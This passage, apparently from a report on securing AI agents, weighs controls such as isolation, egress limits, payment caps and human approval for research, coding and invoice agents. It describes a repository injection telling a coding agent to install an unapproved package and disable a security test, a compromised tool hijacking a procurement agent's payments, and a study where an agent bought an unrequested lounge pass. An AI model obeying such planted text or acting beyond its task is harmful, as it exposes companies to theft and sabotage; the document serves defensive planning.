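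People who use the agent's reports should check important figures against the original source. For a project lasting several weeks, the agent can save its notes, with links to their sources, before each rebuild of its machine. A reviewer can then check the notes, and the agent can continue from them on the new machine. The main danger is that somebody later connects the agent to the company's internal documents and nobody reassesses it.

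The coding agent justifies the full set of controls: isolation, a broker, egress control and a lock file. Even with these controls, the Five Eyes advice, strictly applied, would rule out the agent if it could read sensitive private code. The public bug reports concern code the company has already published, so the company could follow the advice more closely by giving the agent only that code. It would withhold the support tickets and leave any bug that requires private code to a developer. The agent would fix fewer bugs, but an attacker who compromised it would find little worth stealing.

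A person should approve each merge and public comment, but needn't approve individual commands on the disposable machine. The company should limit the number of proposed fixes to what its reviewers can read properly, and shouldn't run the agent if nobody has time to review them. The repository should enforce some rules automatically, in case reviewers miss something. In an example from OpenAI, a repository contains text instructing a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The company can configure the repository to reject both changes.

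The invoice agent is the hardest to justify because it reads documents from outsiders and a rebuild can't recover a payment. The Five Eyes agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In their scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

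OpenAI recommends enforcing payment limits in the payment system itself, where a compromised agent can't change them. A limit per payment isn't enough, because 20 payments of $3,000 would send an attacker $60,000 in one day. If there were also a daily cap of $5,000 and someone checked the account every morning, the loss would probably stay below $10,000. If nobody noticed for 14 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, the same cap would allow a loss of $70,000.

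Human approval of a payment helps only if the approver has something to check it against. In Yan's study, 11 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action agreed to a $25 airport lounge pass that the task didn't call for. An approver should see the purchase order and the supplier's stored bank details from the company's own records, not the agent's summary. A person should confirm any change to those bank details by calling the supplier on a known number.

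Most companies can get much of the benefit without giving an agent authority to pay. The agent can read each invoice and fill in a form. Conventional software can then compare the form with the purchase order, pay the account already on file if they match, and send the invoice to a person if they don't.
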